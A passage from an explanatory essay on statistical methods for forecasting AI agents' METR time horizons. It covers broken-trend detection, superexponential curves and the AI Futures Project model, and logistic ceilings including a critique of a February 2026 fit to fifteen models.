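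To estimate τ, the forecaster can try every plausible date, fit a, b and c by least squares for each, and keep the date with the smallest sum of squared errors. The forecaster has to exclude dates very close to either end of the data, because a break there fits one or two models almost perfectly whatever the trend. The data usually don't determine the best date precisely. For example, if no model came out for four months, the sum of squared errors changes only slightly as τ moves within that gap.

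Extra parameters always reduce the squared errors, so the forecaster needs a rule for deciding whether the reduction is large enough. Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n × ln(SSE / n) + k × ln(n)

Here n is the number of models, SSE is the sum of squared errors, and k is the number of fitted parameters. The curve with the lower BIC is preferred. A break adds two parameters, τ and c. With 12 models, they raise the BIC by 2 × ln(12), or about 5 points, so the broken line must reduce SSE by at least 34% to have the lower BIC.

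An ordinary significance test of whether c differs from zero has a 5% chance of a false alarm if someone chose the break date in advance, for a reason unrelated to the horizons. The chance is higher if the forecaster first searches for the date where the break seems strongest, because this amounts to running many tests. Ten independent tests at the 5% level give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the chance of a false alarm is lower than if they were independent, but it is still well above 5%.

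A forecaster can use simulation to set a fair threshold for accepting a break in the line. The forecaster generates thousands of artificial data sets from an unbroken line with the observed scatter, runs the full search for a break on each, and records how much the best break improves the fit. The break in the real data is convincing if it improves the fit by more than the best break does in 95% of the artificial sets. Kwa and colleagues left this kind of test for future work, saying that with so few models they could not tell whether the faster pace since 2024 was noise. They did find that o3 lay above the long-run line (p = 0.006), which suggests that something had changed by April 2025 but doesn't show when.

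The formula also assumes that the line bends without jumping. Suppose the doubling time stayed at 207 days but a new training method gave every later model a one-time doubling of its horizon. A broken line fitted to the next two years of data would treat the jump as a steeper slope, with a doubling time of about 145 days. The jump would bring every arrival date forward by 207 days, whereas the steeper slope would bring distant dates forward by years.

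### Proposed break dates

The earliest proposed date for the speed-up is the start of 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave a doubling time of seven months since 2019, with a possible speed-up to four months in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* argued that the TH1.1 results had confirmed the speed-up. It put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with threefold before. As a check on METR's tasks, it cited the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and also began rising about twice as fast in early 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggested that the speed-up happened because developers had begun using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes, to train models for long sequences of actions.

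The unit of measurement could explain part of the 2024 speed-up, but not all of it. Horizons rose from about four minutes to about 40 between late 2023 and the end of 2024, and Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks in this range barely get harder as they get longer. However, their ability estimates, which do not assume that each doubling of human time is an equal step in difficulty, follow METR's points almost exactly, so any bend in METR's points in 2024 also appears in the ability estimates.

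Epoch AI explained the change by model type instead of date. It fitted one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and a separate line to all others, using data from 2023 on. The pair predicted later results best across METR's TH1.1 horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and a mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A line with a simple bend would not separate this jump from the steeper slope. Epoch AI could not say which feature of the models was responsible, because reasoning, heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power at run time all arrived within a few months. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted later results nearly as well, and no single growth rate stood out.

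A fourth index, built from the WeirdML benchmark, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each WeirdML task and have no outside tools, so training agents to act over many steps may not help much there. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

The latest candidate for a starting point is October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up research at the company. It estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and that month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. On the main measure, an index of benchmark scores called AECI, progress was 1.9 times as fast.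 According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thought AI assistance had probably caused most of the gain but had no decisive evidence.

Outsiders cannot check this break properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. On LessWrong, *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph with other trend lines. A one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fits the data well. In its assessment, METR argues against a jump alone. The two readings use the same data points and differ mainly in which models each line connects.

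If the 131-day doubling time for time horizons had halved, the frontier would have grown from 12 hours in February 2026 to 167 hours by October. Reports in November put it at about 40 hours. The gap may exist because an index and a time horizon measure different things, or because unreleased models are ahead of public ones, but it is a good reason not to assume that a break found in one measure applies to another.

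METR has met the same problem elsewhere. OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text show a break in trend that two broad capability indices do not. On December 5, 2026, METR suggested that the discrepancy could arise because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), this is a hypothesis from a research note, a format METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

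### Whether the faster pace will last

A forecaster who accepts the 2024 break still has to decide whether to extend the new slope. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would start slowing in 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. When developers begin using reinforcement learning, it takes a small part of their computing power, so they can increase it tenfold while adding little to the total. If it starts at 1% of the power used for the rest of training, it reaches the same level after two tenfold increases. After that, each increase requires a comparable increase in total computing power. The same limit applies if the gains came from letting models use more computing power at run time.

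Kwa and colleagues had already suggested a year earlier that the gains from training agents might be a one-time boost. But they thought such training was more likely to raise the growth rate, and they expected automated AI research to raise it too once horizons reached tens of hours.

A temporary speed-up has a lasting effect because growth at the old pace then resumes from a much longer horizon. Two years of 3.5-month doublings produce horizons about ten times longer than two years of seven-month doublings. If the doubling rate falls steadily to the old pace by the end of 2026, a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 grows to 167 hours by about November 2027. Without a slowdown, it reaches 167 hours in March 2027. The two scenarios reach the 125-year target almost four years apart.

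Some evidence for a slowdown came from the 80% horizons. Readers of the essay pointed out that these were nearly flat after GPT-4, rose quickly while developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to roughly the earlier slope after o3. Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon had surprised people, lay on the straight line through o3 and GPT-5.2 at 80%. Until then the two measures had moved together, with doubling times of 204 and 207 days in the 2025 paper. A strong model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so it falls at a length where the suite still has a number of tasks and is better measured. The comparison therefore suggests that the 50% figure for Opus 4.6 was too high.

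Even allowing for an error of that size, the forecasts based on the old pace were too low. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. Cotra concluded that after ten more months of progress, agents were unlikely to still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks. The reported 40 hours is at least twice what Cotra estimated the long-run trend implied for the end of 2026.

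This shows that the frontier is far above the old trend line, but it doesn't show that the frontier kept climbing at the 2024–2025 pace. The table projects the horizon to November 20, 2026, starting from either METR's published estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 or the 7 hours 38 minutes METR obtained after correcting for noise in the task lengths.

| Pace after early February 2026 | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 7 hours 38 minutes |
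|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.5 months | 79 hours | 50 hours |
| Slowing steadily to 7 months by the end of the year | 52 hours | 33 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 31 hours | 20 hours |

The reported 40 hours is below both of the faster projections from the published estimate. It falls between the steady-pace and gradual-slowdown projections from the corrected estimate. To reach 40 hours, the horizon doubled every 5.5 months if it started at the published 12 hours, or every four months if it started at the lower, corrected estimate. Both doubling times would be shorter if the 40-hour models came out well before METR's update. Both also depend on comparing TH1.1 horizons with TH2 horizons, and a difference in difficulty between the suites could account for much of the gap.

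From the newer figure, the horizon needs just over two more doublings to reach a working month, or 167 hours. Counting from November 20, 2026, it reaches that length in July 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months, in late October 2027 if it doubles every 5.5 months, and in February 2028 if the old seven-month pace returns immediately.

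## Fitting curves that speed up

If progress keeps getting faster, a straight or broken line soon falls behind it. Forecasters who expect this use a superexponential trend, a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking. Switching to this curve moves the forecast for a horizon of one working month by a few weeks or months, but it can move forecasts for distant targets by years. In a model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, the parameter that controls the acceleration can move those forecasts by decades.

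### The formulas

In the formulas below, y is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon, t is the release date, and the forecaster estimates the other letters from the data. The simplest accelerating curve is a quadratic, which adds one term to the straight line:

y = a + b × t + c × t²

If c is above 0, the number of doublings per year, b + 2 × c × t, rises by the same amount every year. The doubling time shrinks but never reaches zero. A forecaster can fit this curve by ordinary least squares, treating t² as a second variable. The curve can be wrong at early dates because it implies that horizons were falling before its lowest point, at t = −b / (2c). If that point lies inside the data, the curve has the wrong shape for the earlier models, however well it matches the latest ones.

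A power law lets the data decide how sharply the curve bends:

y = a + b × (t − t0)^p

Here t0 is a starting date the forecaster chooses, such as the release of GPT-2. With p = 1 the curve is a straight line, and with p = 2 it is a parabola whose lowest point is at t0. The power has to apply to the logarithm of the horizon, because if the horizon itself grew as the fifth power of elapsed time, it would double with every 15% increase in elapsed time, and each doubling would take longer than the last.

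The doubling factor d describes acceleration per doubling instead of per year. Each doubling takes d times as long as the one before. If the first takes T months, then n doublings take

time = T + T × d + T × d² + … = T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

For d = 1 this becomes T × n, the arrival formula for an exponential trend. The formula also works when n is not a whole number.

The last family is the hyperbola, in which the horizon grows as the time left before a date t_c runs out:

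horizon = A / (t_c − t)^k

If d is below 1, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into T / (1 − d) months, and the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. A hyperbola also becomes infinite on a definite date, t_c.

A curve with a constant d below 1 is the same as a hyperbola. Each doubling multiplies the time left until t_c by d, which gives the hyperbola with k = −1 / log2(d). A d of 0.9 corresponds to a k of about 6.6. The textbook hyperbola, with k = 1, corresponds to a d of 0.5, so each doubling would take half as long as the last.

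Least squares alone cannot find p, d or t_c, so the forecaster has to search for the best value, as with a break date. For the hyperbola, the search can only cover dates after the newest model's release, because the formula has no meaning beyond t_c.

### A worked example

For example, a horizon of 12 hours in early February 2026 is 3.8 doublings from a working month, 7.4 from a working year and 14.3 from 125 working years. If the first doubling takes four months and d = 0.9, dⁿ for the working month is 0.67, so reaching it takes 4 × (1 − 0.67) / 0.1, or about 13 months. For the working year, dⁿ is 0.46 and the time is about 22 months. For 125 working years, dⁿ is 0.22 and the time is 31 months. The formula also works when d is above 1, because the numerator and denominator are then both negative.

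| Target | d = 0.9 | d = 1 (exponential) | d = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 13 months (March 2027) | 15 months (May 2027) | 16 months (June 2027) |
| 2,000 hours | 22 months (November 2027) | 30 months (July 2028) | 35 months (December 2028) |
| 250,000 hours | 31 months (September 2028) | 57 months (November 2030) | 81 months (November 2032) |

The gap between the fastest and slowest curves is 3 months for the first target, 13 for the second and 50 for the third. The choice of d therefore has little effect on forecasts for month-long tasks, but it largely determines forecasts for tasks that take people a century.

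This gap grows faster with distance than the shift from a wrong doubling time, which is proportional to n, the number of doublings to the target. For small departures of d from 1, the shift is roughly

T × (1 − d) × n × (n − 1) / 2

which grows with the square of the number of doublings. For the working month and d = 0.9 it gives 2.1 months, close to the exact 2.0. For 125 working years it gives 38 months instead of the exact 26, because the approximation ignores how short the last doublings have already become.

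The first doubling time, T, matters as much as d because every time in the formula is proportional to T. A forecaster who assumes d = 0.9 and a first doubling time of seven months predicts a time horizon of one working month after 23 months, eight months later than a forecaster who assumes a constant four-month doubling time. For a horizon of 125 working years the order reverses, and the accelerating curve reaches it after 55 months, almost three months before the exponential one. Which forecast is more aggressive therefore depends on the target.

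Acceleration also makes the choice of target less important. Raising the target from one working year to 125 adds 28 months to the forecast when d = 1, but under ten when d = 0.9, because the later doublings take less time.

With the newest measurement, the choice of d matters even less for the nearest target, a working month. Starting from the reported 40 hours on November 20, 2026, and assuming the first doubling takes 3.6 months, all three values of d give a date between late June and early July 2027. The dates for 125 working years still range from early 2029 to the end of 2031, depending on d.

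Acceleration could also start later. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months until it reaches 167 hours in May 2027, and d = 0.9 applies only from then on. The horizon reaches a working year after 28 months and 125 working years after 42 months, the latter more than a year earlier than on the straight line. The two curves are identical until May 2027, so measurements taken before then could not distinguish them.

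### How much the choice of family matters

The quadratic, the power law and the hyperbola can agree closely up to the present and still give different forecasts. To measure how much they differ, we can make each curve match the same three facts: GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in February 2019, the frontier stood at 12 hours in early February 2026, and the next doubling took four months. Each curve has three free parameters, so these facts determine it exactly. This calibration doesn't fit the curves to all the models, but it isolates the effect of the formula.

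| Curve | Months to 167 hours | Months to 2,000 hours | Months to 250,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, doubling every 4 months | 15.2 | 29.5 | 57.4 |
| Power law, p = 1.44 | 14.8 | 27.9 | 51.6 |
| Quadratic | 14.6 | 27.3 | 49.4 |
| Hyperbola, or constant d = 0.954 | 14.3 | 25.6 | 42.8 |

The straight line is included for comparison and leaves out GPT-2. Extended back to 2019, it would give that model a horizon of about 0.02 seconds. The three accelerating curves reach a working month within about two weeks of each other, but they reach 125 working years up to nine months apart. A forecaster who has decided that progress is accelerating still has to choose between these curves, and the present horizon and pace are not enough to decide which one to use.

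The calibration also limits how strong the acceleration can have been. If d has been constant since 2019, it is about 0.95 with these numbers. With a d of 0.9, extrapolating back from a 12-hour horizon and a four-month doubling time would place a two-second horizon in 2014, five years before GPT-2. Anyone who uses 0.9 with these starting values has to assume that the acceleration became stronger only recently.

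The date at which a hyperbola reaches an infinite horizon depends heavily on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% success rate with the success rate of the people METR hired, so a model's horizon is the task length at which its success curve crosses the human one. GPT-5's horizon by this measure was 4.5 hours, against 2.3 hours at 50% success. A straight-line fit to these human-relative horizons gives a doubling time of 1.9 months and a one-month horizon in December 2026. Fitting the 50% horizons the same way gives a doubling time of 6.8 months and a one-month horizon in November 2030.

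As tasks get longer, people's success rate falls more slowly than that of most models measured so far. If a model's curve becomes as shallow as the human one while staying above it, the two never cross, so the horizon is infinite. The post fits a hyperbola to this horizon and gets September 2, 2026 as the date when models beat people at every task length. The people METR hired may have had weak incentives to finish long tasks, so the post also tries higher human success rates. If people would succeed at 80% of 16-hour tasks, rather than the measured 22%, the date moves to April 2027. Extrapolating the slope of the models' success curves instead gives about 2029, but that slope is very noisy.

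These dates are less dramatic than they sound, because by the same extrapolation METR's human testers would complete only about 3% of one-month tasks. A model could therefore have an infinite horizon on this measure and still fail nearly all tasks that long. An addendum to the post reports that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had already effectively matched the human slope.

### The AI Futures Project's model

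The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses d in a more elaborate way. It forecasts several milestones, from the Automated Coder (an AI that can do all of an AI company's coding) to superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks). It uses the time horizon only for the first milestone, to estimate how capable an Automated Coder has to be.

The model measures capability in "effective compute", the amount of computing power a company would need to train an equally capable AI with today's methods. Effective compute rises when companies buy more chips and when they find more efficient algorithms. The model first converts METR's trend of horizon against release date into a trend of horizon against effective compute. It then extends that trend until the horizon reaches the length that the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs, using d to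 make each doubling of the horizon easier or harder than the last. Finally, it simulates when a leading company will reach the effective compute required for that horizon, given its chips, staff and help from AI.

So d describes how the horizon grows with effective compute, and only indirectly how it grows over time. With d = 1, the horizon's doubling time stays constant only while effective compute grows steadily. Slower growth in chips would lengthen it, and AI that speeds up research would shorten it. Fitting d directly to release dates mixes all these causes together, so adding a separate allowance for automated research then counts some of the acceleration twice.

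The group favours d below 1 because, if AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, its horizon must at some point become infinite, which never happens on an exponential trend. Kwa has called this a good argument, but it depends on agents failing long tasks because the tasks are hard. Long tasks also have many steps, and if each step carries a small risk of an error that the agent can't undo, its success rate on a long enough task falls below 50% however clever it is. The speed-up since 2024 also doesn't show that the horizon is already on its way to becoming infinite. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the model, leaned against that reading in December 2025, because other benchmarks had sped up too and companies could not keep scaling up reinforcement learning at the same rate.

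The value of d has a large effect on the model's dates. One reader changed only this parameter on the model's website. With the default settings, raising d from 0.92 to 1 moved the forecast for superintelligence from July 2034 to "After 2045". With parameters that the AI Futures Project had chosen to reproduce a 2027 scenario, raising d from 0.85 to 1 moved it from December 2027 to November 2034. The table adds two of the project's own comparisons, one for the older model behind *AI 2027*. That model forecast a "superhuman coder", a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder.

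| Milestone and settings | Accelerating horizon | Exponential horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, default settings | July 2034 | after 2045 |
| Superintelligence, 2027 settings | December 2027 | November 2034 |
| Automated Coder, Kokotajlo's settings | 2029 | 2034 |
| Superhuman coder, *AI 2027* model | January 2027 | September 2028 |

In the worked example, moving d from 0.92 to 1 delays the 125-year target by less than two years. The delay in the AI Futures model is much longer, probably in part because the model assumes that the growth of computing power will slow around 2030. Slower growth then further delays any milestone pushed past that date. The model also starts with a doubling time longer than four months.

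In Kokotajlo's runs with an exponential horizon trend, the Automated Coder arrives in 2034, but it arrives in 2030 with the four-month doubling time that has held since companies began scaling up reinforcement learning. The faster pace nearly cancels the five-year delay caused by assuming that the trend doesn't accelerate. Kokotajlo doubted whether the other settings should stay fixed in such a test, because changing the shape of the trend may also change what a long horizon means, and so which horizon an Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo couldn't say whether a one-month horizon at 80% success would be enough or whether the horizon would need to be 100 years.

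In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to four and the required horizon from three years to one. In the worked example, lowering the required horizon alone shortens the forecast by six months if d = 1 and three months if d = 0.9.

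Kwa sees the sensitivity to d as a reason to distrust the method. In January 2026, Kwa wrote for METR that there is "little data" on how superexponential future growth will be, and that changing d could move the date of the first Automated Coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presented Kwa's alternative, which has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model. In Kwa's model, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The model leaves out time horizons and assumes no superexponential growth in capability. Its median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

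Although Kwa's assumptions are deliberately conservative, that date is more than a decade earlier than the latest Automated Coder dates that the AI Futures model produces through d. The comparison is loose because the milestones differ, but it suggests that the very late dates come from extending an exponential horizon trend to a very distant target. It also suggests that dropping the assumption of superexponential growth doesn't by itself imply slow progress.

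The AI Futures group came to share some of this concern. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that disagreement over superexponential growth could lead to "vastly different predictions". They now use three methods to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, based on time horizons, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, and give uplift the most weight. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1.

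Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and takes 21 months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, it would take 18 months. This change in d moves the date by three months, compared with more than two years for the 125-year horizon target, because the uplift target is much closer.

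Nobody knows the present value of uplift well. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, while an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. With the other two estimates unchanged, the arrival is 44 months away if uplift is now 1.04 and 13 months away if it is 4. The method replaces uncertainty about the shape of the curve with uncertainty about its starting point, which better measurements could reduce. The authors found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates, but they chose the parameters for all three and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views.

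The group's latest revision came from a different kind of acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 10, 2026) responded to METR's assessment of the speed-up at Anthropic. METR attributed perhaps 80% of that speed-up to AI. Everyone in the group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In their model, AI's help with research makes effective compute grow faster, which can bring a milestone forward by years even if d is exactly 1.

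## Fitting curves that level off

On a curve that levels off, the time horizon approaches a ceiling but never crosses it, so it reaches targets just below the ceiling late and never reaches targets above it. Forecasts of distant targets therefore depend heavily on the height of the ceiling, and past horizons give almost no information about that height. A fit published in February 2026 implied a ceiling of about three hours and 20 minutes, but METR had already measured a longer time horizon for one model.

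### Ceiling and inflection point

The usual formula is a logistic function of the release date t, multiplied by a ceiling K:

horizon = K / (1 + e^(−r × (t − m)))

Here r is the growth rate while the horizon is far below the ceiling K, which gives an early doubling time of T = ln(2) / r. The date m is the inflection point, where the exponent is zero and the horizon is half the ceiling. The number of hours gained each month rises until m and falls after it.

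On a logarithmic chart nothing special happens at m, because the curve bends downwards all the way along. At any moment its doubling time is

T / (1 − horizon / K)

When the horizon is a tenth of the ceiling, its doubling time is about 11% longer than at the start. The doubling time is twice as long at the inflection point and ten times as long at 90% of the ceiling. Claiming that AI has passed its inflection point is therefore a strong claim, because it implies that the horizon now takes at least twice as long to double as it did at the start. The curve is also symmetrical, so the horizon approaches the ceiling as quickly as it first rose from zero. A forecaster who uses this curve therefore assumes how abruptly growth ends as well as the level at which it ends.

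### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

Let E stand for the exponential that the curve follows at the beginning, E = K × e^(r × (t − m)). Substituting it into the formula gives

horizon = E / (1 + E / K)

While E is a small fraction of K, the denominator is almost exactly 1, so the horizon is almost exactly E. Early data can determine E but not K and m separately, because E depends on them only through K × e^(−r × m). If the ceiling K is ten times higher and the inflection point m is later by ln(10) / r, or 3.3 doubling times, E doesn't change.

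The table shows two such curves, with ceilings of 200 and 2,000 hours. Both start out on an exponential that doubles every four months and passes 12 hours in early February 2026. Their inflection points are in June 2027 and July 2028.

| Early February | Exponential | Ceiling of 200 hours | Ceiling of 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11 minutes | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 2025 | 90 minutes | 89 minutes | 90 minutes |
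| 2026 | 12.0 hours | 11.3 hours | 11.9 hours |
| 2027 | 96 hours | 65 hours | 92 hours |
| 2028 | 768 hours | 159 hours | 555 hours |
| 2029 | 6,144 hours | 194 hours | 1,509 hours |

In February 2026 the two curves are 5% apart. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, spans a factor of 12.

The ceiling delays a target by

delay = T × log2( 1 / (1 − target / K) )

compared with the exponential. A target at half the ceiling arrives one doubling time late, and a target at 1% of the ceiling arrives less than two days late if T is four months. With a 2,000-hour ceiling, the horizon reaches a working month in late May 2027, two weeks behind the exponential. With a 200-hour ceiling it gets there in March 2028, and with a 150-hour ceiling it never does. A ceiling matters to a forecast only if it is within a few multiples of the target.

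### METR's objection

METR gives two reasons on its page of current estimates for not fitting a logistic trend. The stronger one is that fitting only the left side of the curve can turn small differences in the data into "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. METR also says the logistic is a poor fit because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. This reason is weaker because a logistic with a very high ceiling is nearly the same curve as the exponential and fits just as well.

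The ceiling estimated from the 2026 measurements depends heavily on where the frontier stood in February. The estimates below assume an early doubling time of 3.5 months, roughly the pace of 2024 and 2025, and the reported frontier of 40 hours on November 20, 2026. If Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours, as METR published, growth since then has been slow enough to imply a ceiling of about 70 hours. If it was 7 hours 38 minutes, METR's figure after correcting for noise in the task lengths, the ceiling is about 170 hours, just over a working month. If it was about six hours or less, the data imply no ceiling. All three values lie inside METR's interval for the model. The calculation also treats the old and new task suites as one scale, which adds uncertainty.

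### A curve fitted to fifteen models

Kwa and colleagues reported that a logistic trend had its inflection point far in the future, and took this as evidence against an early plateau. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) reached a different view in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, using newer data. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, choosing the curve with the smallest mean squared error in the horizons themselves. Its inflection point fell on June 6, 2025, eight months before they published.

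They then offered an explanation. In their account, the gains from larger models and more training data had run out, and a separate technology, the training behind reasoning models, had taken over. They gave each technology its own S-curve and multiplied the two:

horizon = a × base × (1 + g × reasoning)

Base and reasoning are logistic functions of the release date that run from 0 to 1, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The numbers a and g set the scale. The model multiplies the terms because reasoning is useless without a strong base model and greatly improves one. In this model, base ability passed its inflection point on November 21, 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and reasoning would reach its inflection point on June 6, 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

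They also tried exponentials and splines in place of the S-curves. The table gives each curve's mean squared error, in square minutes, on the models used to fit it, and what each curve was fitted to.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Fitted to |
|---|---|---|
| Single logistic curve | 27 | horizons in minutes |
| Two-part model, S-curves | 204 | successes and failures on tasks |
| METR's exponential | 340 | logarithms of the horizons |
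| Two-part model, splines | 512 | successes and failures on tasks |
| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,875 | successes and failures on tasks |

An error of 27 means the logistic curve typically misses a model's horizon by about five minutes, while METR's exponential misses by about 18 minutes.

Ge and colleagues note that the curves were fitted by minimising different quantities, so comparing them on squared error in minutes isn't fair, and that their own curves have more parameters than METR's. They had too few AI models to hold any back for testing. They call continued exponential growth plausible and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

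### How the fit holds up

Their caveats matter more than the gap between mean squared errors of 27 and 340 suggests. The logistic curve had the lower squared error in minutes, but it was fitted to minimise that measure, which depends mostly on the newest models. The total squared error of METR's exponential over 15 models is about 5,100, and a 71-minute miss on one recent model would produce that much.

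A logistic curve with a ceiling near 200 minutes fits the older models badly. METR's estimates rose by 45 minutes between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August. If the curve climbs at that speed around its midpoint, its early doubling time is about three months. Extended back to February 2019, it gives GPT-2 a horizon of roughly a ten-thousandth of a second, more than 13 doublings below the two seconds METR measured.

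The extra parameters don't explain the ranking either. The logistic curve has three parameters and the exponential has two, so some improvement was guaranteed. But the two-part model with exponentials has more than eight times the error of METR's curve, even though it contains that curve as a special case (g = 0). This can only happen because the curves were fitted to different objectives. The table therefore mostly reflects differences in fitting method and is poor evidence about the shape of the trend.

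Later models provide a better test, and for that the height of the ceiling is needed. Ge and colleagues don't print it, but it must be twice the curve's height on June 6, 2025. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists METR's estimates from that summer: 92 minutes for o3, released in April, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, which xAI released in July. The curve therefore stood at about 100 minutes in early June, and the ceiling is about 200 minutes. (Kwa and colleagues give o3 110 minutes, which would raise the ceiling to about 220.)

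METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart on December 19, 2025, seven weeks before the paper came out. The model's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was about 45% above the ceiling, on the same task suite that Ge and colleagues had used. The lower end of its interval was 1 hour 49 minutes, which is below the ceiling, so this estimate alone doesn't rule the ceiling out. Opus 4.6 came out in the same week as the paper. Its horizon of 12 hours is 3.6 times the ceiling, and the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is also above it.

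Part of that excess arises because METR changed its task suite. GPT-5's horizon rose by a factor of 1.55 when METR moved from TH1 to TH1.1, so the ceiling would be about 310 minutes (just over five hours) on the new suite. Opus 4.6's horizon is still 2.3 times that ceiling, or 1.5 times after METR's correction for noisy task lengths. The reported frontier of 40 hours in November 2026 is almost eight times the ceiling, if the newest suite is comparable.

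A measurement error that affects every AI model equally can't reconcile the ceiling with the newest results, because correcting it would move the ceiling by the same factor. Only an error confined to the newest models could do that, and it would have to be larger than any METR has found.

The two-part model did better, but its ceiling was probably still too low. Its reasoning factor reaches its inflection point in June 2026 and can at most double after that. Base ability is already past its own midpoint by then, so it can also at most double, and the ceiling is at most four times the curve's height in June. The model tracks METR's long-run exponential until July, and that exponential stood at four or five hours in June, so the ceiling can't be much more than 20 hours. That is half of the reported 40 hours, although the change of suites may account for part of the gap. Two curves fitted to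 the same 15 AI models thus had very different ceilings, one of about three hours and another that could be several times higher, which is the instability METR had warned about.

### A product of S-curves

The idea behind the two-part model doesn't depend on either ceiling. Ge and colleagues prove a theorem about the product of several technologies that each follow their own S-curve, represented by k logistic functions with equally spaced inflection points. Before the first inflection point, every factor grows exponentially, and the product grows k times as fast as one factor. Each time a factor passes its inflection point, the product's growth rate drops by the rate of one factor. After the last inflection point, the product is flat, staying between a quarter of its maximum and the maximum.

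With four factors, the doubling time rises to 1.3, 2 and then 4 times its starting value after the first three inflection points. So a fixed set of technologies that are all growing from the outset gives a trend that slows for years before it stops. The doubling time of METR's horizons was steady or shrinking from 2019 to 2025, so the theorem in this form doesn't match them.

The trend stays close to a straight line on a logarithmic chart if new technologies keep arriving and their gains overlap. In the two-part model, reasoning multiplies the horizon by 1 before it exists and eventually by 1 + g. Suppose each new technology eventually multiplies the horizon by 16, which is four doublings, and one arrives every 16 months. The horizon then doubles every four months on average, even though the gain from each technology levels off.

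If the latest technology is the last, the only growth left is what remains of its four doublings, so a horizon of 40 hours would end up between 40 and 640 hours. It would reach a working month only if at least two of the four doublings remained. Until the growth ran out, the chart would look the same as if another technology were on its way.

This is why passing a predicted ceiling is weak evidence that no ceiling exists. The horizons of Opus 4.6 and its successors refute the forecast of a stall at about three hours. But a forecaster would also expect those horizons if reasoning could add more than the fit allowed, or if something else had begun to contribute. Ge and colleagues say that curve fitting can't show whether another breakthrough of the same size is coming, and that this is a question for people who know the field.

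The best recent evidence on that question is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, in which METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would keep progress from speeding up further, according to Mowshowitz. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as a reason to reject the strongest form of the bottleneck argument, which holds that extra research labour achieves little without more computing power for experiments. AI labour had already roughly doubled the pace of progress without hitting that limit. Davidson still considers a later bottleneck plausible, because some of the best algorithms may only work, or only be discovered, at larger scales of training. Progress would then slow if the computing power for training stopped growing.

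### Levelling off without a fitted ceiling

A forecaster who takes this possibility seriously can choose a prior for the ceiling, a probability distribution based on other grounds, instead of estimating the ceiling from the data being fitted. The prior can be set for the date when growth slows or the level at which it stops.

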